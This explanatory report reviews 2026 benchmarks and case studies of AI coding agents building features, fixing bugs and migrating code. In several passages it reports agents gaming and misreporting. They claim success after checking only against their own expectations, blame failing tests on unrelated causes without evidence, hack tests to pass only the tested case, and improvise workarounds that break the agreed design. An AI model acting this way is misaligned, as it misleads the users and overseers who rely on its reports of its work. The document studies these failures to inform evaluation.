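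In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on version 2.0, the best in its comparison. The leading scores in date order, 13.4% in June, 54.6% and then 45.5% in October, and 49.1% in November, do not show a huge leap, a setback and a partial recovery. The 13.4% is for Diamond and the 54.6% is for Main, on which Claude Opus 4.8 had already scored 34.3% under the older rules. The score then fell to 45.5% because the same model, Claude Opus 5.5, was given a harder test.

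Scores on the same version and set are easier to compare. Claude Fable 5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 points on Main in version 1.0, and Claude Fable 5.2 beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 3.6 points on version 2.0. Small gaps like the second should still be read with caution. Epoch AI notes that on version 1.1 the models ran in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so part of a gap can come from the harness. Reasoning effort can also affect scores. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond at its best reasoning effort in Cognition's results, but 5.7% in Anthropic's, which held all models to one effort level.

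### Thoroughness

Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. The thoroughness criteria cover unstated requirements that a change must meet to be correct and that an agent could infer from the request and the code. They are meant to catch patches that appear to answer the request but leave a serious fault behind.

Cognition's first example is a bug that appears in two places when the request mentions only one. A thorough agent finds and fixes both. The web shop's refund code is an example of this, and the Tiktoken change described earlier, which left out an existing repair step, is a similar, real case.

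Other unstated requirements matter to the people who will work on the code later. Cognition lists reusing the project's existing functions, following its conventions and writing tests that would catch a bug. It says that in its experience with Devin, models struggle with such constraints and with the long-term effects of their changes, and people then have to step in.

The scores don't separate failures caused by missing an unstated requirement from those caused by the difficulty of the work itself. There is some indirect evidence that missed requirements cause failures. The reference changes in FrontierCode 1.0 were smaller than those in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, yet agents found FrontierCode harder. The gap remained in version 1.1, where GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on Main and 74.1% on DeepSWE, but Main consists of the hardest tasks, so this comparison overstates the gap. A better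 experiment would give agents the same tasks twice, once with the short request and once with the maintainer's full list of criteria.

Thoroughness also covers only what an agent can infer, so even a perfect score would not show how agents perform when they need knowledge that isn't in the repository.

### Cognition's stake in the results

Cognition sells a coding agent and trains its own models, so it has an interest in how the benchmark ranks them. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) led with the new model's score of 50.0% on version 1.1, within one point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a 64% lower cost. A company that writes a test can easily train its models to suit that test, even unintentionally.

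Six weeks later, on version 2.0, SWE-2's gap behind GPT-6 Astra grew from 3.3 points to 18.9. SWE-2 was probably just weaker on harder work, which is a simpler explanation than Cognition having tuned it to the older version. Kimi K3, the model Cognition built SWE-2 from, fell by almost exactly as much. SWE-2 also trailed GPT-6 Astra by about 30 points on Terminal-Bench 4, and Cognition published the result anyway.

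Rankings from other groups also suggest that FrontierCode isn't badly skewed. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists Senior SWE-bench scores of 39.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 36.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 34.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, the same order as on FrontierCode 1.1. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) describes another benchmark that uses experts' criteria to grade changes in codebases the agent has never seen. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came sixth of seven models on that benchmark and was also near the bottom on FrontierCode 2.0, although it came third on DeepSWE. These results support the rough order of the models, but they can't confirm that the best agents fail half of the time on a typical job.

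### Private tasks

Cognition keeps most of the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training, as some did with SWE-bench Verified. But outsiders can't easily audit private tasks the way OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro's public ones.

Keeping tasks secret also protects the requests and grading criteria better than the solutions, because many tasks come from changes that are already public. Snorkel AI caught models copying fixes from newer releases of the software they were working on, and removed five tasks from its scores. The internet rule in FrontierCode 1.1 addresses the same problem.

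Cognition relies on its own quality control to make up for the lack of outside scrutiny. Each task's author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a wrong solution past the grader, and Devin looks for further loopholes. The author then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference one, to see whether the grader unfairly rejects it, and four solutions of different quality, to check that their scores spread out. An experienced lead and a Cognition researcher review every task, and researchers solve a random sample themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

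Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode produces 81% fewer false positives (wrong solutions that the grader accepts) than SWE-Bench Pro. Elsewhere in the announcement, they make the broader claim that it has 81% fewer grading errors of all kinds than "other leading benchmarks". The figure comes from Cognition's own analysis of agents' runs. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), a commentary on the launch, calls the figure the benchmark's real selling point if it holds up.

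With fewer false positives, a patch that passes would probably be good. But false negatives matter more in explaining the low scores, because a grader that rejects good patches makes agents look worse than they are.

### Maintainers' tastes

Maintainers disagree about what they would merge, and each task reflects the judgment of people from one project. The Context argues that Cognition's checks make this judgment more consistent but not objective. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) supports the claim about consistency, finding that scores repeat when a judge regrades patches with the same list of criteria. But two maintainers could still write different lists, and one might block a merge over the multi-line warnings while the other let them through.

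This objection is stronger for criteria about design than for criteria about behaviour. Whether refunds match charges isn't a matter of taste, and Cognition prefers ordinary tests wherever they can settle a question. But failing to meet a single design preference can reduce a score from 90% to zero. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, which gives partial credit, about one run in ten lost credit under rules of this kind. The strongest models lost the most, perhaps because they had more credit to lose.

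The benchmark may also be stricter than the projects themselves. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition says its audits often found subtle faults in the original changes, including a security hole that it reported to the maintainers. Some differences may come from combining or rewriting tasks. But if the original human changes would fail the new criteria, a failing patch from an agent may be no worse than what the project accepted. Grading the human changes in the same way, as METR did, would show how strict the standard is.

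### No review comments

Agents in FrontierCode submit once and get no feedback. Lu and colleagues say the agents have the same context as a human contributor, but a human could ask the maintainer a question before starting and would normally get comments after submitting. Claude Opus 4.8 could probably have fixed the warning messages after a one-line comment.

As in METR's study, a single attempt is a fair test of what agents can do without an expert but a poor measure of how much help they need. A patch that needs one more line scores zero, just like one that needs a complete rewrite, although a maintainer would fix the first in a minute and might need an afternoon for the second.

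## Can agents build a feature across many files and then extend it?

Agents can often build part of a large feature from a detailed specification, but they usually fail to keep the feature correct while extending it if nobody tells them about their mistakes. In an October 2026 test, the best of ten agents got the first stage of a feature right 84% of the time and the whole feature right 49%. Across all ten, success fell from 63% to 29%.

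### Why features are harder than fixes

A bug report describes something that goes wrong, and often how to trigger it, so an agent can reproduce the fault and trace it. A feature request describes behaviour that doesn't exist yet. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RACE-Bench* that the agent has to infer what the new behaviour should be, decide how it fits into the existing code, and keep everything else working.

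Features also tend to be much larger. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureBench*, compare the average SWE-bench task with the average task in their own benchmark that adds to an existing codebase:

| Average per task | SWE-bench | FeatureBench |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the task description | 195 | 4,818 |
| Lines in the reference solution | 33 | 790 |
| Files in the reference solution | 1.7 | 15.7 |
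| Functions in the reference solution | 3 | 29 |
| Fail-to-pass checks | 9 | 63 |

An agent has many more chances to miss something in a change that touches 16 files than in a change to one or two. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) ran six combinations of model and harness on 2,487 Python tasks. Successful runs tended to involve changes that covered less of the codebase and touched code with fewer connections to other modules. The pattern held for all six combinations, though it was only moderately strong.

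The same model also scores lower on larger jobs than on single fixes. *SWE-EVO* (2025) tests whether agents can make all the changes in a new release of a Python project. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of these tasks, compared with 72.8% of the single fixes in SWE-bench Verified.

### FeatureBench removes a feature and asks for it back

Developers often build a feature over several pull requests, which makes it hard to extract from a project's history. Zhou and colleagues start from the finished software. Their program runs the tests for one feature and tests for other features, and records which functions each test calls. It then deletes the functions that only the chosen feature needs. The other tests must still pass on the reduced code, the feature's tests must fail, and restoring the deleted code must make all the tests pass again.

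The agent has to rebuild the missing part. It gets a long description that includes the name, inputs and outputs of each function the tests call. The benchmark has 200 tasks from 24 Python projects. In about a sixth of the tasks, the agent has to build the feature from scratch, without the surrounding codebase.

At launch, GPT-5.1-Codex solved 12.5% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11.0%. On average, their code passed just over 40% of a task's fail-to-pass tests, so they often built a good part of the feature without finishing it. On tasks from projects that SWE-bench also uses, Claude Opus 4.5 solved only 5.2% when run in another harness, OpenHands, though it had solved 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified.

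The most common error in Claude Opus 4.5's failed attempts was a name that Python couldn't find. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to agents editing one file without updating the references it needs to other files. Agents also guessed what a component in another file looked like instead of opening the file to check.

The best later score on all 200 tasks appears to be 14%, or 28 tasks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) achieved it in *CodeSpec* with DeepSeek-V4-Pro by having the agent turn its design into checks it could run. The same model solved 23 tasks in Claude Code. These results are weak evidence of what the best agents of late 2026 can do, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro is well behind the strongest models on similar work. Nobody seems to have published a full set of results for those models.

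The line counts overstate how much code an agent must write. Shayanfar and colleagues found that comments and documentation make up 33.8% of the lines in FeatureBench's reference solutions. Without them, the average solution would be about 520 lines, still many times longer than a SWE-bench fix. The tasks are also easier than most new features in one respect, because the surrounding code was written to work with the missing part. A developer who adds something new usually has to change existing code to accommodate it.

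Zhou and colleagues also showed agents the hidden tests on a sample of 30 tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex's success rate rose from 20% to 63.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 10% to 60%. Some of this gain must come from details in the tests about the expected behaviour, but the agents could evidently write most of the code once they had a reliable way to check it. Removing the function descriptions from the prompt had a much smaller effect. GPT-5.1-Codex solved one fewer task and Gemini 3 Pro two fewer.

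### Where plans break down

Scores are much higher on RACE-Bench, which gives agents the fail-to-pass tests from the start. It has 528 real feature additions from the same 12 Python projects as SWE-bench. Liu and colleagues ran three harnesses with the same model, DeepSeek V3.2. AutoCodeRover solved 28.8% of the tasks, TraeAgent 52.7% and mini-SWE-Agent 70.1%.

The harness made a large difference. AutoCodeRover searched narrowly and rarely made unnecessary edits, but often missed necessary ones. TraeAgent sometimes opened an interactive program that it couldn't exit, and about a fifth of its runs produced no patch that the grader could apply.

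Liu and colleagues also compared each agent's work with the change that the project had merged. They looked at whether the agent understood the goal, found the right files, changed the right functions and covered the main steps of the developers' solution. These are the results for mini-SWE-Agent, leaving out patches that the grader could not apply:

| | Patches that passed | Patches that failed |
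|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the goal, out of 10 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Necessary files found | 95% | 75% |
| Necessary changes to functions covered | 84% | 58% |
| Steps in the developers' solution covered | 53% | 28% |

A language model scored the agent's understanding of the goal about equally whether the agent succeeded or failed. The agent failed at turning the goal into a complete set of changes. The figures for steps are low partly because they measure how closely the agent followed the developers' version, and there is usually more than one way to build a feature. In a sample of successful attempts, 27.8% did not fully match that version.

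TraeAgent often began editing as soon as it found one plausible file. If the edit caused an error, it followed the error message and never went back to look for other files. When Liu and colleagues made it search for all the relevant files first, it solved four of 16 tasks that it had previously failed, but failed some it had previously solved.

DeepSeek V3.2 is now an old model. The agents could also see the tests, which should have made the goal easier to understand than in live projects, which seldom have tests in advance.

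### How FEATUREARC tests a growing feature

Developers usually extend a feature after its first version, so an agent's early decisions affect its later work. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) points out that if a benchmark supplies fresh human-written code for each request, the agent never has to build on its own bad design.

Wang and colleagues built *FEATUREARC* to test how well agents build on code they wrote earlier. It covers 73 features from 53 open-source projects written in Python, Go, TypeScript and Rust. Each feature has between 2 and 10 stages, 3.6 on average. The typical stage takes 426 lines of code, not counting tests, and the average stage changes about eight source files.

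In one task, the first stage adds a function that starts a job and returns its ID. The second stage adds a function that calls the first one and waits for the job to finish. The third lets users upload files as input. If the first function returns the wrong ID, the second function will probably wait for the wrong job.

AI agents found these sequences by searching each project's history for successive extensions of the same feature. The pipeline removed those extensions from the finished code to create a starting point, then restored them one at a time to check that each extension's tests failed before it was added and passed afterward. The researchers reviewed the final set by hand.

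The agent receives a specification for the first stage and has up to four hours to build it. When it stops, hidden tests check the result, but the agent doesn't find out whether it passed. It then gets the next specification in the same session and continues from its own code, including any mistakes. After the last stage, a separate set of tests checks the whole feature. This is L4 on the delegation scale described earlier, where the user says nothing about previous stages.

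| Agent's model | First stage | Whole feature |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 37.0% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.3% | 34.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.4% | 31.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 60.3% | 26.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 61.6% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6% | 23.3% |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 60.3% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 56.2% | 19.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.1% | 17.8% |
| **All ten** | **62.7%** | **28.5%** |

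Testing only the latest addition would have missed many of the failures. A quarter of the 273 runs that passed the tests for the last stage failed the tests for the whole feature.

### How much of the fall is compounding?

Some of the fall from 62.7% to 28.5% would happen even if agents did no worse at later stages. If an agent passes each stage independently with probability p, it passes all n stages with probability pⁿ. At 62.7% per stage, that gives 39% for two stages, 25% for three and 15% for four.

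But stages that started from correct code did slightly better than first stages. When an agent had passed every stage so far, it passed the next one 70.1% of the time. A better estimate is therefore:

chance of passing all n stages = 0.627 × 0.701ⁿ⁻¹

We can use the number of features of each length to compare both estimates with the results. We calculated the observed figure for three or four stages and the count of 13 long features from Wang and colleagues' published totals.

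| Stages | Features | Predicted at 62.7% per stage | Predicted with 70.1% after the first | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 39% | 44% | 44% |
| 3 or 4 | 44 | 20% | 26% | 31% |
| 5 or more | 13 | 7% | 11% | 1.5% |
| **All** | **73** | **22%** | **28%** | **28.5%** |

The second estimate is very close to the overall result, partly because the 70.1% comes from the same runs. Still, compounding is enough to explain most of the fall, since an agent that gets seven stages in ten right will usually get at least one of four stages wrong.

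The exception is features with five or more stages, where agents completed two of 130 runs, compared with about 15 expected at an 11% completion rate. There are only 13 such features, and they may just have been harder. When agents had made no earlier mistakes, their pass rates showed no clear decline in later stages, staying between 66.6% and 77.7%. But the runs that reached later stages without a mistake probably involved stronger agents and easier features, which could hide a decline.

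Agents can sometimes complete long sequences of changes. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models 69 tasks with 5 to 15 steps each, such as upgrading a Lua interpreter from version 5.1 to 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 passed every step in 18.5% of its attempts. Tasks averaged 8.3 steps, so if all steps were equally hard and independent, this would require passing each step roughly 82% of the time. Many steps came with sample tests that the agent could run, which may have helped. There were 38 tasks that no model completed.

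### Agents build on their own mistakes

Both estimates assume that an agent cannot recover from a failed stage, and in *FEATUREARC* agents rarely did. Only 14 of the 525 runs with a failed stage ended with a working feature. Recovery was possible because the final tests check only the finished code, so an agent could make a mistake in the first stage, fix it in the third and still pass. If agents had done this often, they would have completed far more features than compounding predicts.

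Agents passed the tests for a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time after passing the previous stage, but 22.6% of the time after failing it. Hard features that cause failures at every stage could explain part of this gap, so Wang and colleagues compared agents working on the same stage of the same feature. Agents that had passed the previous stage succeeded 72.6% of the time, while those that had failed it succeeded 29.0% of the time. This comparison doesn't remove differences in ability between agents, but the gap also appeared within each agent's own results.

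In 72.9% of the failed later stages, a mistake left over from an earlier stage caused at least part of the failure, and in 47.1% it was the only cause. Three language models assigned these labels, and the first author checked 90 of them and agreed with all 90.

Long sessions seem to matter less than whether the previous stage succeeded. Success rates differed by 47.6 percentage points between stages that followed a success and those that followed a failure. An agent may also fail because it loses early instructions when the harness summarises the conversation, but among stages that took similar amounts of work, success rates with and without a summary differed by only five or six points.

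In 94.9% of the stages that came after a failure, nothing in the agent's record suggested that it had noticed the error. Agents also didn't work very differently after a failure. For the nine agents that ran in Claude Code, the median number of actions was only 4–18% higher after a failed stage, and Claude Opus 5.5 still devoted about 15% of its actions to testing.

### Why an agent's own tests say so little

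Agents stopped with their own tests passing in 73.8% of stages. The work passed the hidden tests for new behaviour in only 52.7% of those stages, barely above the 50.4% for all stages. When the agent's last test failed, the work still passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time. The agents' own passing tests were even less reliable after a failed stage, when only 24.5% of the stages that ended with them were correct.

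In the web shop from earlier, for example, an agent that treats tax as rounded on each item will write a test that expects $0.30, and the wrong code will pass it.

More thorough testing helped only somewhat. Agents ran checks on every listed requirement in 68.4% of stages, and 54.9% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% of stages where the checks covered only some requirements.

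To check whether the hidden tests were at fault, as they often were in SWE-bench, the first author examined 60 stages in which the agent had checked every requirement and seen its tests pass, but had failed the hidden ones. In all 60, the agent could have found the information it needed to pass. A specification stated outright what the failed test expected in 34 stages. The expected behavior followed from the specifications in 12 more, and from the project's existing code in the other 14.

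Some mistakes were basic. In 18.1% of the stages that failed, the hidden tests couldn't compile, usually because the agent had left out a required name or given a function the wrong kind of input or output. About three-quarters of the missing names appeared in the specifications. An agent's own tests can't catch such a mistake if they use the names it chose.

In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent blamed an unrelated or older problem. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code from before the stage, but it did so in only 23 cases. Some of these explanations may have been right, since many of those stages passed the hidden tests. But a user who reads that a failure is unrelated usually has no evidence beyond the agent's claim.

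In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng and colleagues similarly found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

### Reporting failures helps, but not enough

Agents in *FEATUREARC* noticed an earlier mistake in only a few cases, and they fixed it in 34 out of 50. The mistakes they noticed were probably the easier ones to fix, so this is only weak evidence that failing to notice mistakes is the main problem.

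Another study from Tencent tested what happens when someone points out the failures. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, ran 12 models on 61 tasks from 34 projects in three ways:

| What the user does | Tasks completed, all models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every requirement at the start | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| Gives requirements in stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
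| Gives requirements in stages and reports failures | 64.1% | 72.1% |

Splitting the work into stages raised the success rate, perhaps because the agent could concentrate on one part at a time. So working in stages isn't harmful in itself. The figures aren't directly comparable with those for *FEATUREARC*, because the tasks differ and the user in this study skips requests for anything that already works.

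Reports of failures added another 12.5 points on average, but when the user reported what was wrong with a failed stage, agents made it fully correct within two rounds of correction only 15.4% of the time. Even when an agent fixed the reported requirement, another was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. A user who can describe a symptom but can't read the code would therefore often have to keep testing and reporting failures.

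Agents also differed widely in how much correction they needed, which isn't visible in the average. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both completed 70.5% of the tasks with feedback, but Kimi K3 received slightly fewer failure reports per task (1.87 versus 2.07). Hy3, an older Tencent model, received 4.03 per task and completed only 36.1%.

### Agents seldom broke features that worked

Agents in *FEATUREARC* rarely broke code that already worked. In 3.3% of the runs that ended with the new feature working, the agent had broken something else in the project. In 7.3% of the runs where each stage's new behaviour worked when the agent finished that stage, part of the feature was broken by the end. This is a good sign for teams that check each stage before moving on.

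These low figures cover only runs that were going well. Across all runs, 11.1% failed the tests for behaviour that worked before the feature was added, and GPT-6 Astra failed them in 20.5% of its runs. We calculate from the published rates that about 14% of the runs with a faulty new feature also failed these tests. Some of those failures may come from code that doesn't compile, which can make every test fail.

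Feng and colleagues found more regressions. When they retested requirements that had worked at an earlier stage, 11.4% had stopped working. This doesn't contradict the 3.3%, because they counted individual requirements in all runs, including runs that had already gone wrong. A user who lets an agent continue from faulty code should expect more regressions than either of the low figures suggests.

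Agents may find it harder to combine features than to keep existing ones working. *EvoWeb* (2026) tested agents on 320 successive requests across 32 web applications. The agents did worse when features from different requests had to work together than on new or old features alone. As requests accumulated, the applications usually still built without errors but crashed more often while running.

### What the FEATUREARC scores leave out

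The contracts in *FEATUREARC* gave agents exact names and error messages, which is much more detail than most users would provide. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the contracts from the reference code and its tests. With a vaguer request, agents would have to decide more of these details themselves.

SlopCodeBench gives some idea of how agents cope with less guidance. Agents write a program from scratch and extend it several times, given only a description of its external behaviour at each stage, or checkpoint. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra at its highest listed effort passed the main tests at 69.4% of checkpoints, but passed every test for a checkpoint and all earlier ones only 16.3% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort scored 74.0% and 14.3%. At most checkpoints, these agents delivered the central behaviour but failed at least one other test. The programs are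 new, so the scores don't measure work on established software.

Other conditions in *FEATUREARC* may have lowered the agents' scores. They worked offline, so they couldn't look up documentation or install another package, although being offline also kept them from copying the solution. Nine of the ten ran in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for its own models, while GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex. RACE-Bench showed how much a harness can change one model's score, so the ranking reflects the harnesses as well as the models. The ranking is also imprecise because each agent tried each feature only once. Hunyuan 4 Preview's 34.2%, for example, has a 95% interval from 23.3% to 45.2%.

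Most of the researchers work at Tencent, which develops Hunyuan 4 Preview, so they have an interest in the ranking. Hunyuan was also one of the three models that labelled the agents' mistakes. However, the scores came from hidden tests, Hunyuan finished 15 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, and the main findings hold for every agent.

The test was designed to give agents no feedback between stages, which makes it harsher than much real use. In Tencent's own records, users sent a follow-up message in 43.5% of sessions. Someone who tried the job-starting function before asking for the next one might notice a wrong ID within a minute. They could report it without reading the code, but they would need to know what to try.

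## Can agents restructure or migrate code without changing what it does?

Agents can rewrite tens of thousands of lines of working software without changing its behaviour, if they can check the new version against the old one. In most documented cases, someone who knew the software set up that check and decided which differences mattered. Agents working alone have rebuilt some large programs almost perfectly, but in an October 2026 benchmark of translating programs into other languages, the best model's versions passed only 70% of the hidden tests.

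### Refactoring, migration and rearchitecture

Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing what it does. Most refactoring is local, such as renaming a variable or moving a few repeated lines into one function. A migration replaces something the whole program depends on, like its programming language or a major library, so it can require changes to hundreds of files. Rearchitecting changes how a program's work is divided among its parts.

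In the web shop from earlier, merging the two copies of the tax calculation into one shared function would be a local refactoring. Rewriting the shop in another language would be a migration, and moving billing into a separate service with its own database would be rearchitecting. Large projects often combine these.

A correct bug fix makes a failing test pass, but a restructuring should leave every test result unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would also meet that standard. Tests can show that the agent broke nothing, but someone still has to judge whether the new structure is better.

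### Checking that nothing changed

The easiest way to check that the code still behaves the same is to run the project's existing tests before and after the change. These tests won't catch changes in behavior they don't cover. They can also fail on a correct refactoring, because some tests call internal functions by name. The agent then has to edit the tests as well, and its edits can hide a mistake that the original tests would have caught.

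A stronger check is to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Nobody has to work out the right answers, since the old version supplies them. This check misses inputs that nobody tried and effects that nobody recorded, such as an email sent twice or records written in the wrong order.

The last check is a staged release. The team sends a small share of its users to the new version, watches for errors and gradually raises the share. Real users supply inputs that testers might not think of, but any errors in the new version affect them. A few days of traffic may not include year-end accounting, and a wrong result that triggers no alarm can go unnoticed.

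Suppose an agent merges the shop's two original tax calculations and, in doing so, rounds once on the total instead of on each item. Tax on three $1.30 items falls from $0.30 to $0.29. The existing one-item test still passes. Comparing the old and new code on one-item and two-item orders also shows no difference, because both methods give the same tax until the third item. A staged release shows no crashes.

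Comparing the old and new code on three-item orders would catch the change, but the new result, $0.29, happens to be the correct tax. The comparison shows only that the two versions differ, so someone who knows the tax rule has to decide which is right. An agent asked only to restructure the code should keep the old version's extra cent and tell the user about it.

### What agents do when they refactor

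Horikawa, Li and colleagues counted 51,412 refactoring operations in 14,998 agent-written commits to open-source Java projects (*Agentic Refactoring*, 2025). OpenAI's Codex made 89% of the commits, so the results mostly describe one product as it was in 2025.

The detailed analysis covers the 3,907 commits whose messages suggested refactoring, and compares them with figures for people from earlier research:

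| What the operation changes | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Only names, inputs or other outward features of a class, function or field | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Outward features and the code inside | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Only the code inside | 27.6% | 24.4% |

The first row, which the paper calls "high-level" refactoring, includes changes as small as renaming a single function, so the term doesn't mean architectural change. The most common operation overall was renaming a variable, which made up 7.6% of agents' operations and 3.3% of people's.

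Agents seldom reorganised a project. They moved classes in only 136 of the 3,907 commits, and five of those commits contained about a third of all such moves. Removing duplicated code was the main purpose of 1.1% of agents' refactoring commits, compared with 13.7% for people, and making code reusable was the main purpose of 4.6%, compared with 12.9%. These comparisons with people are shaky because a language model labelled the purposes of the agents' commits from commit messages and similar data, while the human figures come from earlier research at Microsoft. The study also can't separate what agents are able to do from what developers asked them to do.

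The effect on code quality was small. Horikawa and colleagues counted "code smells", which are patterns that often signal poor design, such as very long functions or parts that depend on each other in a circle. The median commit left the number unchanged, and the average fell only because a few commits removed many smells. Operations that changed both the interface and the internals of code shortened the affected classes by a median of about 15 lines. Moving part of a class into a new subclass shortened the original by a median of 87.5 lines, but some of that code was now in the subclass, so the project as a whole may not have become simpler.

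More than a third of the refactoring operations (36.6%) were in commits whose messages didn't suggest refactoring. The true share is probably higher, because the words counted as signs of refactoring include "add", "fix" and "change". A commit called "Add CSV export" that also renamed a variable would count as announced refactoring. Someone reviewing an agent's bug fix therefore often has to check unrelated restructuring too.

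### Refactorings that break other people's code

Horikawa and colleagues measured what agents changed, and did not test whether the programs still behaved the same. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, come closer to that question. They looked for breaking changes, which are changes that can stop other code from working, such as removing a function or altering the inputs it accepts. Their program searched for 17 such patterns in pull requests to Python projects, 4,798 from agents and 1,026 from people. The table gives the share of file edits that contained at least one:

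| Kind of change | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| **All** | **3.45%** | **7.40%** |

Agents did better overall but worse on refactoring and chores. They also did worse on performance work, which Ferdous and colleagues group with features and fixes as building rather than maintenance. So agents did worse in all three kinds of work that should not change what the program does for users.

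The overall lead means less than it seems to. The human pull requests contained about 36 file edits each and the agents' about five, so people were probably doing different and larger jobs. Maintainers may also break an interface on purpose, after discussing it with users. The program can't distinguish deliberate breaks from accidental ones, so some of the changes may have been deliberate, even in the refactoring row.

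The detector also checks only the form of the code. It flags a renamed function even if nobody outside the project uses it, and it would miss the shop's change in rounding because the function's name and inputs stay the same. Two of the researchers checked 94 flagged edits and agreed with the detector on about 95% of them, but this check can't show how many breaking changes it missed. The figures are a reason to review agents' refactoring more closely than their bug fixes, but they don't show how often real users' code stopped working.

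### Replacing the engines inside SkyWalking

Apache SkyWalking is a nine-year-old open-source tool for monitoring running software, with hundreds of production deployments. It has several small languages for writing rules for processing monitoring data, and it relied on Groovy, a general-purpose scripting language, to run those rules. One of its maintainers used agents to replace Groovy with compilers that turn the rules into bytecode, the instructions that Java's runtime executes.

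*Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project*, the maintainer's March 2026 account of work on Apache SkyWalking, reports about 77,000 changed lines in 10 major pull requests over about five weeks. The project also rebuilt SkyWalking's internal queues, which cut the number of threads (tasks running side by side) from 36 to 15. The maintainer estimates that this work would normally have taken a senior engineer five to eight months.

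The maintainer made the main design decisions before any agent wrote code. The internals could change completely, but the rule syntax, the configuration keys and the names and tags of every metric had to stay the same, because users had built dashboards, alerts and scripts on them. Another of SkyWalking's compilers already worked the way the new design would, so it could serve as a model.

Anthropic's Claude Code did most of the coding. It started each major change in plan mode, where it read the relevant code and proposed an approach. The maintainer corrected the plan before letting it write any code. Google's Gemini reviewed every major pull request, partly to find errors that appear only when several threads run at once. OpenAI's Codex did small, well-defined jobs and checked the tests.

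To test equivalence, the maintainer designed a framework that ran more than 1,290 rule expressions through both the old and new engines and required identical results. Every pull request also had to pass SkyWalking's existing end-to-end tests, which start the whole server with real databases. The comparison was of little use for checking the new queues, whose faults might depend on timing, so the maintainer relied on the end-to-end tests for those.

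When Claude ran into something that conflicted with the plan, it often improvised a workaround that broke the intended design. The maintainer writes that "AI agents don't yet know when to stop and ask." Watching for this, stopping the agent, revising the plan and starting again became a regular part of the maintainer's work.

Claude also sometimes made tests pass with a hack that handled only the tested case. The output was right, but other contributors could not have extended the code. In other cases, Claude misunderstood what the code should do and wrote tests that expected the wrong result. Codex caught some of these errors. Checking against the old engine's results protected better against them, because users already relied on that software and Claude could not change the expected results to fit its own code.

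The SkyWalking case is good evidence that agents can write most of the code in a deep restructuring of production software, but poor evidence that they can do so without an expert. An expert chose the design, drew up the compatibility rules, built the comparison and interrupted the work when it drifted. The account comes from the person who ran the project, and it gives no figures for that person's hours or for faults that users found after release. The 1,290 expressions can't have included every private rule that users had written.

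### Migrations of scientific software

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, brings together eight projects with the same division of labour. Scientists and engineers used agents on research software, mostly in biology, and wrote up their own results.

One group moved MHCflurry, a program used in immunology and cancer research, from the TensorFlow and Keras machine-learning libraries to PyTorch. The change covered nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files. People already used MHCflurry's released trained models, so the new version had to load them and make the same predictions. It loaded them unchanged, and its predictions matched the old ones within small tolerances. The group released the result as version 2.2.0.

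Another group used agents to rewrite STAR in the programming language Rust. STAR matches fragments of RNA to their places in a genome. It has more than 20,000 lines of C and C++, and many research pipelines depend on its behaviour. On 10,000 fragments from yeast, the two programs agreed on 99.8% to 99.9% of the results. At the lower rate, they would disagree on about 185,000 results in a run of 100 million. A biologist has to look at which fragments differ to judge whether that matters.

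Speed was often the reason for a rewrite. RustQC combined 15 quality-control tools into one and cut the total running time on a large dataset from more than 15 hours to 15 minutes, with numerically equivalent output. But making a tool faster didn't always require a rewrite. A Rust version of FastQC, a related tool, ran three times as fast as the Java original, and developers then sped up the Java version by the same amount.

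In seven of the eight projects, people put most of their effort into checking. They chose the test data, decided how much difference to allow and investigated mismatches. They found agents' own reports of success unreliable, much as in *FEATUREARC*. Agents often produced a first version quickly, but the remaining edge cases took the most work. Real data kept exposing edge cases that small artificial datasets had missed. Some mismatches occurred because agents simplified the original method where they shouldn't have.

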